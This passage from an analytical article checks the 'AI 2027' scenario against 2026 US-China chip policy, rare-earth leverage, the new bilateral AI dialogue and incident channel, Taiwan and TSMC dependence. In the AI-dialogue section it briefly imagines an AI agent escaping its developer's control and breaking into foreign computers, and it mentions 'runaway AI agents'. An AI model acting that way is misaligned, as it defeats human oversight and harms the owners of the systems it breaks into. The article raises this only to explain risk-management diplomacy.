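A week later the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centers abroad. This tested China's leverage, and Beijing did not end the truce in response. Two days later, Xi welcomed Trump to Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. On 24 November China extended the suspension of its gallium, germanium and antimony export ban by two months, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

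Rare earths therefore did not give Beijing a veto over American chip policy. China may have held back because the new rule did not affect chips inside China, or because Beijing preferred to raise the matter before the January deadline. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists the restrictions on AI chips among the disputes that the Shenzhen meeting left unresolved.

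### What the governments said about AI

American and Chinese officials began talks on AI safety before Trump returned to office. They met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Under Trump, AI returned to the agenda through the trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China and the United States held their first AI discussion under their trade consultation mechanism in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the negotiations. Bessent said afterward that he wanted shared protocols for dangers such as runaway AI agents and attacks by non-state groups, according to the *Hong Kong Economic Journal*. He said AI companies were responsible for preventing accidents and could slow down whenever they liked.

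Trump and Xi approved two arrangements that month. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) lists them as an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with another session in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House's version is almost identical but uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, instead of "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use this term, but the Chinese text does not use it.

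The channel could be useful if, for example, an AI agent escaped its developer's control and broke into computers in the other country. A prompt warning might stop the victim from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the governments have not said publicly who will staff the channel, which incidents they will report or what should happen after an alert. The article also cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without common criteria, the risk of misreading an accident remains.

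Bessent described a somewhat broader agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods falls well short of agreeing on a standard that models must meet. The law scholar Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The article, published on 24 November, still described the next session of the dialogue as planned for that month.

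In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The same day, Trump told the APEC meeting that the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

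None of the published agreements limits how either country trains or uses AI. A treaty that did would need a way to check how each side uses its chips, and neither government has publicly proposed one. *AI 2027* predicts that China's arms control overtures will fail in August 2027, so it is too early to judge that prediction. In Shenzhen, Xi asked for coordination and Trump refused rules, which fits the prediction fairly well. But the governments already have an official dialogue and have agreed to warn each other of accidents, which gives any later proposal a better starting point.

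### Taiwan

China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. Its military held large exercises around the island in April and December 2025, and in both it practiced blockading Taiwan's ports.

AI 2027 has Party hawks urge action against Taiwan in August 2027, so that claim cannot be checked yet. It may be hard to judge even then, because outsiders do not know what Party members say in private. Some members probably favor action against Taiwan in any year, and the Chinese military already rehearses blockades. AI 2027 is more specific about the hawks' motive, which is to take away the West's chip advantage. In public statements, Chinese officials describe the exercises as warnings to supporters of Taiwanese independence and to foreign governments that help them, without mentioning AI.

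Diplomacy between Washington and Beijing was fairly calm in late 2026. In September the two countries' militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. In Shenzhen, Xi urged the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump said, according to the Chinese account of the meeting, that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. Earlier American administrations used the same wording, so it is not clear evidence of a concession. Beijing has long wanted Washington to go further and say that it opposes independence.

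#### American dependence on TSMC

In the AI 2027 scenario, TSMC makes more than 80% of American AI chips in August 2027. That date has not come, but the prediction seems likely to hold. TSMC makes the main AI processors of Nvidia and AMD, as well as the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centers. Samsung and Intel make only a small share.

The share made in Taiwan is a little lower because TSMC began producing Blackwell processors in Arizona in October 2025. But nearly all advanced AI chips still go through packaging plants in Taiwan, so a blockade could hold up even chips whose silicon was made in Arizona. American dependence on the island will fall substantially only when packaging plants elsewhere can handle large volumes.

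But a blockade would not remove the American advantage quickly, because the chips already in data centers would keep running. In mid-2026 there were at least 27 million H100e outside China and about 2.6 million inside it. Chinese factories were adding roughly 1.1 million a year. At that rate, China would need more than 20 years to match the existing foreign stock, even if nobody else made another chip. This is a rough estimate, because older chips would wear out and the United States would expand production elsewhere. On this estimate, a blockade would mainly stop the gap from growing, which matters most if the decisive period of AI development is still several years away.

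A move against Taiwan would also hurt Chinese companies, since the Blackwell chips they rent abroad are made there. In the scenario, Party hawks have few options between accepting the chip controls and threatening Taiwan. The real Chinese government had rare-earth licensing, a much safer and less damaging way to put pressure on Washington, and it got results within months.

### How much of an arms race there was

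AI 2027's arms-race premise partly held. Both governments treat AI as strategically important, and Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race. He was reluctant to add safeguards after the September summit because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

The administration's decisions were less consistent with an AI race. It suspended a technology control to get magnets and approved H200 sales to China in exchange for a share of the proceeds. The suspension could still fit a race, because a long magnet shortage would have hurt American arms production as well as carmakers. The H200 approval is harder to explain that way, because a government that expected AI to determine the balance of power within two years would have been unlikely to let its rival buy such a powerful chip for revenue.

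This is less of a problem for *AI 2027* than it may seem, because the scenario does not have the US government take AI fully seriously until early 2027. It describes Washington in 2026 as distracted and inconsistent, which is reasonably accurate. The scenario is less accurate about China, whose leaders it describes as already alarmed in mid-2026. China's actual leaders turned away most of the H200s they could have bought, and in negotiations they pressed for lower tariffs and fewer restrictions on Chinese companies in general.

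Trade could still affect the predictions for 2027. In the scenario, Washington can tighten its chip controls in August of that year without worrying about Chinese retaliation against American industry. But China will probably still refine most of the world's rare earths then, and it could slow export licenses for them again. The proposed ban on Blackwell sales in the annual defense bill may show much sooner whether China would retaliate, since the ban could become law only weeks before the truce expires on 10 January.
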